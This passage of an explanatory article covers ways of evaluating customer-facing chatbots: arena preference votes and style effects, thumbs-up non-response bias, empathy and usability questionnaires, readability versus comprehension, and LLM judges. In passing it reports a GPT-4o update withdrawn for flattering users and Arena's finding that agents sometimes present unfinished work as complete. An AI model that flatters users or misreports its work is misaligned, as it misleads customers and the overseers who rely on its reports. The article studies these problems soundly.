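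The team applied this to three datasets. The first contains votes from Chatbot Arena in mid-2024. In the second, MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts judged each pair of replies. The third, PRISM, focuses on controversial topics and values. The table shows the approximate share of relevant pairs in which people preferred the reply with more of the trait, calculated from the published kappas.

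| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| More verbose | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| More empathetic | 54% | 73% | 64% |
| Friendlier | 53% | 71% | 62% |
| More formal | 53% | 62% | 65% |
| More polite | 51% | 71% | 63% |
| More concise | 40% | 28% | 36% |

Politeness had almost no effect on preferences in Chatbot Arena but a large one in MultiPref, so anyone claiming that "people prefer polite chatbots" needs to specify which people and which requests. Preferences also varied by task within Chatbot Arena, where people tended to choose longer, more formal replies for help with CVs and cover letters but concise, less formal ones for professional emails.

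In MultiPref, when the judge found a difference in factual correctness, that difference predicted people's choices better than verbosity did. Correctness has a strength of only 0.07, compared with 0.34 for verbosity, because its relevance is lower. The judge found a difference in correctness in just 14% of pairs, compared with 96% for verbosity. The strength figures therefore don't show that people care more about length than about truth.

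Even that result depends on whether the judge can recognise correct answers. To check the judge, one member of the team labelled 100 pairs for ten traits. Where both considered a trait relevant, they picked the same reply 86% of the time on average, but only 61% for factual correctness. The findings on length and politeness have better support, with 90% agreement on length and 82% on politeness.

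Expert raters also prefer longer replies. In MultiPref, the preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-expert raters and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. None of these figures shows that a trait caused raters to choose a reply, since friendlier replies may also be longer or more complete.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", but the version the public could download was different. LMArena, as the site was then called, complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena also published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the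 experimental model, whose replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and compared its replies with the experimental version's published replies. The strength for verbosity was 0.97, so the experimental version wrote the more verbose reply in at least 97% of all pairs. The strength was 0.95 for both enthusiasm and active engagement with the user. For formality it was −0.37, so the experimental version was usually less formal where the two differed.

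When LMArena added the public version of Maverick, it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The experimental version also lost ground once LMArena controlled for style and sentiment, so these had earned it some of its votes. They may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions could also differ in the quality of their answers. The more practical problem for deployers was that they couldn't download the model that earned the advertised score. Training on people's choices can also exaggerate a trait they favour, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users.

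### Preferred replies and correct ones

In July 2026, Arena began measuring correctness separately from votes. Its software extracts the claims in each reply that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The reply with the higher average probability wins on factuality. Across more than two million claims, models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their preference scores. A long reply full of facts can win votes because it seems thorough, even if it contains more errors.

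Arena's combined ranking gives factuality a weight of 25% by default. A reply with no checkable claims beats one whose claims are mostly false and ties with one whose claims are mostly true. Ranking on factuality alone would therefore favour an assistant that avoids checkable claims. For example, "I can't say when your refund will arrive" could not lose to "look for it by Friday" on factuality, so penalising the evasive reply depends on the customer's vote.

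A factual check addresses the worry behind style control more directly because it tests for errors, whereas style control removes credit for length whether or not the extra words are accurate. A shop would have to run the check against its own policies and payment data, since the date of a customer's refund is not on the web.

### Thumbs, surveys and missing answers

Most shops can't ask a customer to read two replies and choose one, so they usually put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply or ask for a satisfaction score when the chat ends. Arena uses similar buttons on Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents on work that users bring to the site. Users can approve or disapprove at every turn, and their last click on a task decides whether the task counts as a success. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week but did not report in its announcement what share of them received a click.

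That share matters because the people who click may differ from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias. Suppose an assistant solves the problem in 8,000 of 10,000 conversations, and unhappy customers are more likely to click.

| | Conversations | Share who click | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 8,000 | 2% | 160 | 0 |
| Problem not solved | 2,000 | 10% | 0 | 200 |
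| Total | 10,000 | 3.6% | 160 | 200 |

Only 44% of the clicks are positive (160 out of 360), although the assistant helped 80% of customers. Suppose an update makes the assistant warmer, and satisfied customers click 4% of the time instead of 2%. The positive share rises to 62% (320 out of 520), even though the assistant solves no more problems than before. A developer who compared the two versions by their thumbs ratings would wrongly conclude that the new one was more helpful.

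Collecting more clicks at the same low response rate does not reduce the uncertainty about customers who stay silent. With 160 positive clicks in 10,000 conversations, the number of satisfied customers could be as low as 160, if all the silent customers were unhappy, or as high as 9,800, if they were all pleased. If 60% of customers answered a survey and 80% of those were satisfied, the range for all customers would shrink to between 48% and 88%. A shop can learn more by choosing 200 conversations at random and trying hard to reach all of those customers than by adding thousands of voluntary clicks. It can also compare people who answer with people who don't on facts it has for both, such as order size and length of delay.

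Agent Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so no model gets an easier set of users. But if one model's manner makes its satisfied users more willing to click, the click data will still be biased in its favour.

Comparisons have missing answers too. On SEAL Showdown, users can skip a comparison only before they see the replies, so the replies can't affect who takes part. When Arena turns an ordinary chat into a comparison, it discards skipped votes and keeps only clear choices. If people skip mainly when both replies seem equally good, the remaining votes will overstate how often they have a preference.

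### Reading satisfaction from later messages

Some users who never click a rating button give their opinion in their next message. Agent Arena looks for explicit praise ("this is exactly what I needed") and explicit complaints ("you misunderstood entirely"), and counts a task as a success if praise outnumbers complaints. Unlike counting clicks, this requires interpreting what users mean. For example, "Thanks anyway" is polite but probably means the task failed. Arena's announcement gives no accuracy figure against users' own reports of satisfaction, so a deployer who copies the method should collect such reports to check it. The method also can't measure the satisfaction of customers who leave without writing anything.

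*Measure only what is measurable* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a customer-service chat consisting mostly of buttons and yes-or-no questions contains hardly any information about the user's experience. A fully written conversation may be enough to judge whether a task succeeded, but judging satisfaction may require more evidence. The paper recommends a questionnaire when the conversation contains too little information.

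They also suggest designing chatbots to prompt more reactions from users. A user may answer an apology with "no problem", or reply warmly to good wishes at the end of a chat. These replies give a classifier more data, but a customer who writes "you too!" may only be being polite. If one version of an assistant says goodbye warmly and another doesn't, their inferred satisfaction scores are no longer comparable.

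User corrections are a more specific signal. Agent Arena's steerability score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Suppose assistant X needs ten corrections in 100 turns and fixes nine of the mistakes, while assistant Y needs two corrections in 100 turns and fixes one. X scores 90% and Y scores 50%, although both leave one mistake unfixed and X's users have to point out five times as many. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time.

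### Abandoned chats, repeat contacts and resolved cases

An outcome measure needs a rule for chats that end without a clear outcome. Suppose four customers ask the shop's assistant about a late parcel, and all leave without clicking a button or asking for a member of staff.

| What happened | Returned within a week | Refund paid |
|---|---|---|
| The customer got the refund and had no more to say | No | Yes |
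| The customer gave up and stopped using the shop | No | No |
| The customer phoned the next day about the same refund | Yes | No |
| The customer got the refund, then asked about a different order | Yes | Yes |

A deployer who counts every chat that never reached a human as a success would count all four. One who counts a chat as a success when the customer doesn't return would get the second wrong by treating the lost customer as satisfied, and the fourth wrong by penalising the assistant when a customer came back to buy something else. Matching repeat contacts by order number as well as by customer corrects the fourth case, but correcting the second requires checking whether the refund was paid.

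The period for counting repeat contacts also needs to fit the task. If refunds take five working days, a customer with a missing refund may not complain until the following week, so a 24-hour limit would miss the failure. If the shop doesn't count phone calls and emails too, an assistant that drives customers to the phone will appear to have reduced repeat contacts.

A payment record is better evidence that the shop solved the problem, though it doesn't show whether the customer had to ask four times. It can also make a mistake look like a success, as when the assistant pays a customer who missed the 30-day limit. When a request leaves no such record, like a question about washing a jumper, the shop has to ask the customer. It should not let the assistant mark its own cases as resolved, because Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete.

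## Asking users: questionnaires on empathy, usability and clarity

Only the customer knows whether a shop's assistant seemed to care or whether its reply was easy to follow. Answers to a single question such as "How empathic was the assistant?" would be hard to interpret, because one customer might be thinking of the apology and another of whether a machine can feel anything. Researchers therefore prefer a scale, a set of related statements whose ratings they combine into one score. The difficulty is finding statements that belong together and also cover the quality being measured.

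### Building a scale step by step

The scale introduced in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues, 2024) is a good example because its developers published the results of every step. They interviewed 18 experts, mostly from psychology and human-computer interaction, about what makes a system seem empathic, and turned the interviews into 100 statements.

Eight other experts then rated how relevant each statement was to empathy. A statement's content validity index is the proportion of experts who consider it relevant. The team dropped 55 statements with an index below 0.6. A common guideline requires an index of at least 0.78, which means that seven of the eight experts must consider the statement relevant. Only 13 of the remaining 45 statements met it. Six researchers discussed all 45, dropped nine and added two reworded ones. By this stage the pool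 no longer contained "The system was easy to understand" or "The system was polite", which describe qualities other than empathy.

Next, 324 people each imagined using a system described in a short text and recording. Each of the nine situations, such as waiting nervously at a doctor's surgery, had two versions, one with an empathic system and one with a purely functional system. Participants rated the 38 statements on sliders from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

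The team ran an exploratory factor analysis on these ratings. This method looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain why some ratings rise and fall together. With two factors, it treats each rating as

rating = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + error

where F₁ and F₂ are a person's scores on the factors and λ₁ and λ₂ are the statement's loadings, which show how strongly it depends on each factor. A program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the ratings. Two factors were enough here, and the team kept the 12 statements with a loading of at least 0.75 on one of them.

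An exploratory analysis can pick up accidental patterns, so a confirmatory factor analysis tests the result on new people. The researchers decide in advance which statements belong to which factor and calculate how strongly the statements should correlate. For example, two statements with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A statistic called RMSEA summarises the mismatch between the model and the data, and values below 0.08 usually count as acceptable.

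For 200 people who each watched one of four animated videos, the RMSEA was 0.084. Removing two statements reduced it to 0.052. But the team had chosen which statements to remove using the same data, so it tested the shorter scale on another 100 people and got an RMSEA of 0.034.

| Step | People | Statements left |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 18 experts | 100 |
| Relevance ratings | 8 experts | 45 |
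| Group discussion | 6 researchers | 38 |
| Exploratory factor analysis | 324 participants | 12 |
| First confirmatory analysis | 200 participants | 10 |
| Second confirmatory analysis | 100 participants | 10 |

The final scale has two parts.

| Factor | Statements |
|---|---|
| Emotional Responsiveness | The system: considered my mental state / seemed emotionally intelligent / expressed emotions / sympathized with me / showed interest in me / supported me in coping with an emotional situation |
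| Understanding and Trust | The system understood: my goals / my needs / my intentions. Also: I trusted the system |

Each part's score is the average of its ratings, and the total is 0.6 times the first score plus 0.4 times the second, so all ten statements count equally.

The statement about trust is in the second part because people who felt understood also tended to trust the system. If an update raises this score, the shop can't tell from the score alone whether customers feel better understood or just trust the assistant more. The statement about coping with an emotional situation also doesn't suit a customer who only wants a refund. The slider has no "not applicable" option, so a low score from such a customer is not necessarily a complaint.

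### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers usually report how consistently people answer the statements in a scale. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total)

Here k is the number of statements (items), and the total is the sum of a person's ratings. If the ratings are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more. Suppose a scale has ten items, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The variance of the total is 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55, so α = 10/9 × (1 − 10/55) = 0.91.

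PETS has an alpha of 0.96 overall, 0.96 for Emotional Responsiveness and 0.87 for Understanding and Trust. These values are high, but that doesn't prove that the scale is valid, or even that it measures a single quality. Suppose a scale has five items on warmth and five on speed, each with a variance of 1. If items within each group correlate at 0.8 and the two groups are unrelated, the variance of the total is 10 + 40 × 0.8 = 42, and alpha is still 0.85.

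Alpha also rises with the number of items. With 20 items that correlate at 0.5, it would be 0.95 instead of 0.91, although the items are no better.

The choice of participants also affects alpha. In the PETS study, some people watched a very empathic system and others a purely functional one. Ratings on all ten statements were therefore likely to be high in the first group and low in the second, which makes the statements correlate. A shop comparing two fairly similar assistants would probably get a lower alpha. The contrast between the two systems probably also raised the scale's test-retest reliability. When 51 participants repeated the study 12 weeks later, the intraclass correlation for the total score was 0.94.

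Finally, the ratings could agree merely because customers who got their money quickly endorse every positive statement about the assistant. PETS is vulnerable to this because all ten of its statements are positive, so a habit of agreeing raises every rating.

### Comparing PETS with other questionnaires

To check what PETS measures, Schmidmaier and colleagues had another 96 people watch the videos and answer both PETS and several established questionnaires. The table shows how scores on the established questionnaires correlate with the two parts of PETS.

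| Other measure | Emotional Responsiveness | Understanding and Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of feelings | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Understanding of messages | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Emotional influence on each other | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Human-likeness | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Trust in the system's performance | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Usability | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The first three measures are close to empathy and have the highest correlations, which supports convergent validity. The low correlations with usability support discriminant validity, since they suggest that people did not simply rate easy-to-use systems highly.

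The result for human-likeness is less certain. In a separate analysis, the upper confidence limits for its correlations with the two parts of PETS were 0.86 and 0.85, above the team's threshold of 0.75 for distinct constructs. In a sample of 96, a correlation of 0.35 would normally have an upper limit of about 0.5, so the two analyses are hard to reconcile. PETS may partly measure how human a system seems. If so, an assistant with a first name and a portrait could outscore a plain one that sends the same replies.

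The team recommends comparing new results with the scores for its four videos, but the published averages for Understanding and Trust seem to be wrong. The most empathic system has 76.2 for Emotional Responsiveness, 49.7 for Understanding and Trust, and a total of 75.5, but the scoring formula gives a total of 65.6. Multiplying the Understanding and Trust averages by 1.5 produces the published totals for all four videos, as if someone had divided the sum of four ratings by six instead of four. Anyone who uses these averages as a benchmark would overrate their own assistant.

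These studies are also limited because none of the participants used the system they rated. Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge this and planned further tests with real interactions.

### PETS with a real chatbot: visible "thinking"

In a January 2026 experiment, *Watching AI Think*, 234 people used a working chatbot and then filled in PETS. Each participant described one habit they wanted to improve and one situation that had upset them, and got a single reply to each. Two groups saw a panel of "thinking" text for five seconds before each reply. One group read that the chatbot intended to be supportive, for example by making sure the user's feelings were "validated and met with empathy". The other read that it would give expert, evidence-based guidance. A third group saw no thinking text.

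| Average PETS score | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Responsiveness | 49.10 | 39.17 | 35.21 |
| Understanding and Trust | 65.36 | 71.62 | 61.72 |
| Total | 55.61 | 52.15 | 45.81 |

Supportive thinking raised Emotional Responsiveness by nearly 14 points, or about half a standard deviation, compared with no thinking. Expert thinking raised Understanding and Trust by about 10 points. Different kinds of text raised the two parts of PETS, which is some evidence that the parts measure different things.

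The final replies varied in wording because OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a new one for each participant's own problem, using the same prompt in all three groups. Random assignment should have balanced the differences in problems and replies across the groups, so they are unlikely to explain the result, but a stricter test would show all participants the same replies to the same problem.

The group without thinking text also saw no five-second panel, and some participants took that pause as a sign of effort. The pause can't explain the whole effect, because the expert group had the same pause and scored 10 points lower than the supportive group on Emotional Responsiveness. A fourth group with a neutral message such as "Preparing your answer" would show how much the pause contributes.

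The result also shows that a developer could easily raise a PETS score without improving the advice. The supportive text stated that the chatbot meant to be empathetic, and participants then rated the chatbot as more empathetic. The ratings are a fair measure of perceived empathy, but some participants found the text patronising or fake, and others were disappointed when an ordinary reply followed it.

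Emotional Responsiveness also varied by topic, averaging 45.4 across the three groups for upsetting situations and 36.9 for habits. A shop that compares this month's assistant with last month's therefore needs a similar mix of requests in both months. Otherwise, more requests about upsetting situations, such as spoiled birthdays, could raise the score even if the assistant hadn't improved.

### Questionnaires for usability, partners and health chatbots

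PETS leaves out much of what a deployer may want to know, such as whether the assistant is easy to find or quick to answer. Three other questionnaires cover more of these topics. Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022) tested the BUS-11, a short satisfaction questionnaire, in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*. Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) aimed to measure how people see a voice assistant as a partner in conversation in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*. *Chatbot Rating Scale (CHARS)* presents a scale for chatbots in health and social care.

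| | BUS-11 | Partner Modelling Questionnaire | CHARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 11 statements, 5-point scale | 18 pairs of opposites, 7-point scale | 25 items, 5-point scale |
| Content | Access, functions, conversation and information, privacy, response time | Competence and dependability, human-likeness, flexibility | Design, interactive experience, functionality |
| What people rated | A chatbot they had just used | The voice assistant they used most, from memory | 36 health and mental health chatbots |
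| Best use | Finding usability problems in a service | Tracking a general impression over time | Comparing health chatbots |

The BUS-11 is based on an earlier 15-item version. For *The Chatbot Usability Scale*, Borsci, Malizia and colleagues (2021) asked 29 designers and users which of 27 attributes mattered for satisfaction with a customer-service chatbot. They kept response time, credibility and understandability, but rejected personality, enjoyment and the ability to read a user's mood. The resulting scale can show whether customers find an assistant slow or confusing, but two assistants with the same score may differ greatly in warmth. The group surveyed was small and included only two women.

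In the 2022 study, older participants rated chatbots lower than younger participants did, so a comparison between services needs customers of similar ages. For the Italian version of the BUS-11, described in *Ciao AI*, Borsci, Prati and colleagues collected 1,360 questionnaires on ten chatbots. Alpha was 0.92, and the rank correlation with UMUX-Lite, a two-item usability questionnaire, was 0.67. A shop that only wants an overall satisfaction score could probably use UMUX-Lite, but the BUS-11 is more useful for finding out what to fix.

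Doyle and colleagues had 21 people talk to Siri, Alexa and a human researcher, then describe in their own words how the three differed. They added terms from existing questionnaires, removed weak ones, and gave the resulting 51 pairs of opposites, such as "flexible–inflexible", to 390 people. An exploratory analysis reduced these to 23 pairs. When 117 of the same people answered again 12 to 18 weeks later, that version did not fit their answers well, so the team cut it to 18 pairs and tested it on a new sample of 254 people. The shorter version fitted better, though several of its fit statistics still fell slightly short of the usual standard.

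The three items on flexibility had an alpha of only 0.47 in that sample. Doyle and colleagues attribute this to the small number of items, and the formula for alpha partly supports their explanation. An alpha of 0.47 for three items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.23, and nine items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.73. Until someone adds more items, a small change in the flexibility score means little.

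The questionnaire's human-likeness items include "warm–cold" and "empathetic–apathetic" as well as "life-like–tool-like". A kind assistant that is obviously a machine would get a middling score for human-likeness, so the questionnaire can't replace a measure of empathy. It is better suited to tracking people's opinion of an assistant over months. Among 106 people who answered it three times, total scores correlated at 0.66 over 12 weeks and 0.77 over four. The participants mostly rated Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, so the results may not apply to text chatbots built on today's language models.

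CHARS had the largest group of raters, with 979 participants including health professionals, researchers and ordinary users. Alpha was between 0.88 and 0.90 for the three factors. Patients and professionals may look for different things in a mental health chatbot, so two chatbots' scores are comparable only if similar people rated both. CHARS scores can't be compared with BUS-11 scores, even as percentages, because the items differ.

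### The trouble with a single question

Many studies use none of these scales. In a footnote, van Miltenburg and colleagues criticise language-technology researchers for typically asking only one question per construct when they have people judge chatbot replies. This leads to "mono-operation bias", where the result depends on one way of operationalising the construct. For example, answers to "Did the assistant care about you?" depend partly on whether customers think machines can care. If researchers ask several questions, they can notice when the answers to one differ in pattern from the rest.

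Studies of voice assistants have had a similar problem. Doyle and colleagues cite a review of 68 studies of speech interfaces, of which 40 used questionnaires. In 38 of these, the researchers had written their own, and many measured a concept with a single question. Results from such studies are hard to compare, even when the studies use the same word for what they measured.

Single questions are also less reliable. In the earlier example, where items correlate at 0.5, one item has a reliability of 0.5, three together have 0.75 and ten have 0.91. Most of the gain comes from the first few items, so a shop whose customers won't answer ten questions can still get most of it by asking a few. A single question is easier to defend when the construct is narrow, as in "How easy was this reply to understand?"

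### Perceived clarity, readability and comprehension

Perceived clarity is a minor part of most of these questionnaires. The experts behind PETS rejected "easy to understand" because it isn't about empathy. Doyle and colleagues dropped "clear–ambiguous" because it didn't fit their three factors. The BUS-11 does include two statements a shop can use, on whether communication with the chatbot was clear and whether its responses were easy to understand.

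A rating of clarity records how easy the reply felt. A readability formula uses only the text and needs no users. The best-known one is Flesch Reading Ease, published by Rudolf Flesch in 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Plain English usually scores between 60 and 70, and text scoring above 90 counts as very easy. In the table, a contraction counts as one word.

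| | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 14 | 1 | 20 | 71.8 |
| Reply B | 19 | 2 | 23 | 94.8 |

For Reply A, the calculation is 206.835 − 1.015 × 14 − 84.6 × 20/14 = 71.8. Both replies score as easy to read, and B is easier because its words and sentences are shorter. As with the formality score, a single word makes a big difference in such a short text. Changing "received" to "got" would raise Reply A's score by 6 points.

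The formula doesn't measure meaning. Reply B would still score 94.8 if someone shuffled the words within each sentence, and "We can pay you" gets the same score as "We can't pay you".

More importantly, customers can misunderstand a reply that is easy to read. Suppose the shop sends Reply A on a Monday: "Your refund request has been received and will be processed within five working days." The shop means that it will send the money by the following Monday. The bank may then take two more working days, so the money may not arrive until that Wednesday. Two customers may both find the reply clear and still expect the money too early. One who counts weekends will expect it by Saturday, and one who takes "processed" to mean "paid into my account" will expect it by the following Monday.

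A comprehension test would catch this. The shop asks customers, "What is the latest day the money should reach your account?" and compares their answers with the correct date. Suppose 100 customers rate Reply A for clarity and then answer the question.

| | Correct day | Wrong day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the reply clear | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Rated the reply unclear | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

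Perceived clarity is 90%, but only 52% of customers understood the reply. Of those who called it clear, 44% (40 out of 90) had the wrong day. People who misread a sentence usually don't realize it, so asking them about clarity can't reveal the mistake.

The shop could try a more explicit reply: "We will send your refund within five working days, not counting Saturday or Sunday, and your bank may need another two working days to add the money to your account." This removes both misunderstandings, but its Flesch score is 57.9, well below Reply A's. Splitting it into two sentences and dropping the "and" raises the score to 72.5 without changing the information. The formula is useful for spotting long sentences, but a developer who used it alone to choose between Reply A and the first explicit version would pick Reply A, which misleads customers.

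Comprehension tests have limits too. Customers who have had refunds before may know the answer without reading the reply, so the shop should also ask some people who haven't seen the reply. A correct answer doesn't show how much effort it took, and someone who had to read the reply three times may answer correctly but be annoyed. The clarity rating measures that effort better, and it should come before the comprehension question because a question about dates can make people notice an ambiguity they had missed.

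A reply can also be clear but answer the wrong question. In Suh and colleagues' study, a user who wanted to adopt a kind but firm leadership style typed "simple steps to adopt", and the chatbot explained how to adopt a child. That reply could still get excellent scores for readability and comprehension.

Users may understand a chatbot's replies and still not know how to phrase their own messages. One questionnaire for speech systems measures this with statements such as "I sometimes wondered if I was using the right word". In Doyle and colleagues' study, these ratings did not correlate significantly with any of the study's three factors, including competence. A deployer who wants to know whether customers can make themselves understood therefore has to ask separately.

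### When to ask

Survey answers can depend on when the survey is sent. A customer who likes Reply B when it arrives may call it insincere once the promised refund is late. An immediate survey is better for measuring how the wording came across, and a later one for measuring whether the company kept its promise.

Timing also matters within a conversation. A single rating at the end doesn't show which reply went wrong. For SENSE-7, Suh and colleagues collected ratings of individual replies and of whole conversations. Over about four weeks, employees of a large technology company took their own tasks and problems to one of four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. After each conversation, they went back through it and rated every reply for empathy from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), or marked empathy as not relevant. They rated each reply overall and on seven dimensions:

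- understanding the user's feelings
- understanding the user's point of view
- responding appropriately
- showing concern
- showing interest
- considering the user's circumstances
- remembering earlier exchanges

Participants considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the 6,997 turns, so requiring an empathy rating for every reply would produce many answers that mean little. Where all seven dimensions applied, alpha was 0.96, so participants mostly rated the dimensions alike. Even so, they rated 8.4% of these turns good on one dimension and poor on another, which an average would hide. Because each dimension has only one statement, it is hard to tell a real conflict from random error.

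When participants rated any reply as poor on any dimension, their empathy rating for the whole conversation was 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, after adjusting for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. Averaging the ratings of individual replies would miss most of this difference. For example, nine replies rated 5 and one rated 2 average 4.7, although the user may remember mainly the bad one.

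The study can't show that the bad reply caused the lower rating, because participants rated the replies only after the conversation had ended. Someone annoyed by the ending may have marked down earlier replies. Overall empathy ratings also correlated at 0.62 with whether users felt they had completed their task, so feeling successful may have led them to rate the chatbot as more empathetic, or the reverse.

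GPT-4 with a prompt that encouraged empathy scored 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than the other three chatbots, which did not differ significantly from each other. The prompt was based on the same seven dimensions that participants rated, so the result shows that a developer can raise questionnaire scores by writing the questionnaire's contents into the prompt. The result is weaker evidence that users would notice the difference without the questionnaire.

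Reading the questions can also change what users want. Participants saw definitions of the seven dimensions before every conversation. One said they had first imagined empathy as phrases like "wow that sounds really hard", but after reading the definitions and having a conversation, they wanted a chatbot that adapted its answers in subtler ways. Having users rate each reply as it arrives would avoid hindsight, but it would interrupt the conversation and draw even more attention to empathy. A shop can measure this effect by asking all customers for a rating at the end of the chat, and a random half of them for ratings during it as well. If the two halves give different final ratings, the extra questions have changed the customers' experience.

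## Using language models as raters

Surveys take up customers' time, and the questions can change how customers experience the chat. An LLM judge can rate every conversation afterwards without asking the customer anything. It is also cheap. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used LLM judges to score about 17,800 emotional-support conversations for about $541, or three cents each. But an LLM judge, like any outside observer, can only guess how much empathy the customer perceived.

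### From transcript to score

The developer sends the judge a prompt containing the conversation, a rubric and instructions on how to answer. For the refund exchange, these could be the customer's message with Reply B, a definition of warmth with descriptions of a few scores, and a request for a whole number. Huang and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 10 and one supporting quotation. The quotation makes odd scores easier to spot, such as a 9 for warmth supported by "look for it by Friday". The quotation doesn't prove what produced the score, because a model can find one to support almost any number.

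A language model judge may score the same reply differently on a second run because it chooses its words partly at random. Huang and colleagues therefore ran their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, twice on each conversation. On a smaller sample, they took the median score of five judges from different model families. The noise was 0.095 points between runs of one judge and 1.439 points between judges, about 15 times as much.

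Running one judge many times therefore barely reduces the error in its scores. If both figures are standard deviations, a single score from one judge has a typical error of about 1.44 points, and averaging ten runs leaves it at about 1.44. Averaging five different judges would cut it to 0.64 if their errors were independent. Models trained on similar data may well make similar errors, which would make the gain smaller.

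### Scores, pairs and checklists

A judge can give each reply a score, choose between two replies, or answer a list of yes-or-no questions.

Choosing between two replies suits tone because levels of tone are hard to define. Few people could explain what separates a 6 from a 7 for warmth, but most can tell which of two replies is warmer. A deployer can avoid forced guesses by allowing ties, as Findeis and colleagues did. However, a comparison doesn't show how warm either reply is. If last month's assistant was very cold, this month's can win every comparison and still be cold. A deployer can address this by comparing each month's replies with the same few reference replies, some warm and some cold.

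Checklists suit empathy better, because much of expressed empathy consists of acts that are either present in the text or absent. The table applies a short checklist to the refund exchange and to the hurtful reply from the section on coding.

| Question | Reply A | Reply B | "These things happen. Next time, order a week earlier." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apologise or show sympathy? (+1) | No | Yes | No |
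| Does it mention the missed birthday? (+1) | No | Yes | No |
| Does it give advice nobody asked for? (−1) | No | No | Yes |
| Does it play down the problem? (−1) | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

When a checklist's total changes, the deployer can see which answer changed. But a stock apology scores the same on a checklist as a thoughtful one, so the checklist needs at least one graded question about how well the reply shows understanding. Splitting the task into small questions also doesn't help with a question the judge answers badly. The models that Kumar and colleagues tested were poor at recognising dismissive replies, so people should check the last row.

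Scoring an assistant on an anchored scale is the most direct way to learn whether it is warm enough, and a deployer can track the score from month to month. This works best when each quality has its own score. Huang and colleagues scored nine qualities, including advice restraint, or knowing when not to give advice. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points on the ten-point scale, but the average of all nine fell by only 0.32. A developer who tracked only the average would have missed a large change in how the model treats upset people. GPT-5 could still hold back advice when told to, since an instruction to listen instead of solving the problem raised its advice restraint score by 3.46 points.

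### Perfect scores that people did not give

Scores are most likely to fail when comparing the best assistants, because a judge that gives them all the maximum can't show which is better. In *EmplifAI*, She, Pereira and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Japanese conversations between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Four models each wrote dialogues for the same 100 situations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the dialogues from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and three crowdworkers rated each dialogue on the same qualities. The table shows the average scores for three of the seven.

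| Model that wrote the dialogues | General empathy: judge | People | Harmlessness: judge | People | Sense of security: judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 4.21 | 5.00 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.25 | 4.04 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 3.99 |
| LLM-jp 13B, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | 3.31 | 3.35 | 2.60 | 2.99 |
| Swallow 8B, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | 2.60 | 3.19 | 2.20 | 2.82 |

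An average of exactly 5 means the judge gave all 100 of GPT-o3-pro's dialogues a 5. Its averages on the other four qualities were at least 4.97, so at most three of the 100 dialogues scored below 5 on any one of them.

The judge also exaggerated the differences between models. Its average scores for general empathy spanned 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 for people's scores. It scored GPT-o3-pro 0.75 points higher than the DeepSeek model, while people saw no real difference. On harmlessness and sense of security, people slightly preferred the DeepSeek model.

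A scoring rule may explain part of the gap for the lowest-scoring models. Dialogues in the wrong format were automatically given the lowest score, which would have lowered the two small models' averages most. If the crowdworkers didn't apply the same rule, their averages for those models would be higher for that reason alone.

For the three weaker models, the correlations between the judge's scores and people's ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. For GPT-o3-pro, they ranged from −0.04 to 0.16 on the four qualities where She and colleagues could calculate them. Both sets of scores must vary for a correlation to exist, so scores that are nearly all 5 can't correlate strongly with others.

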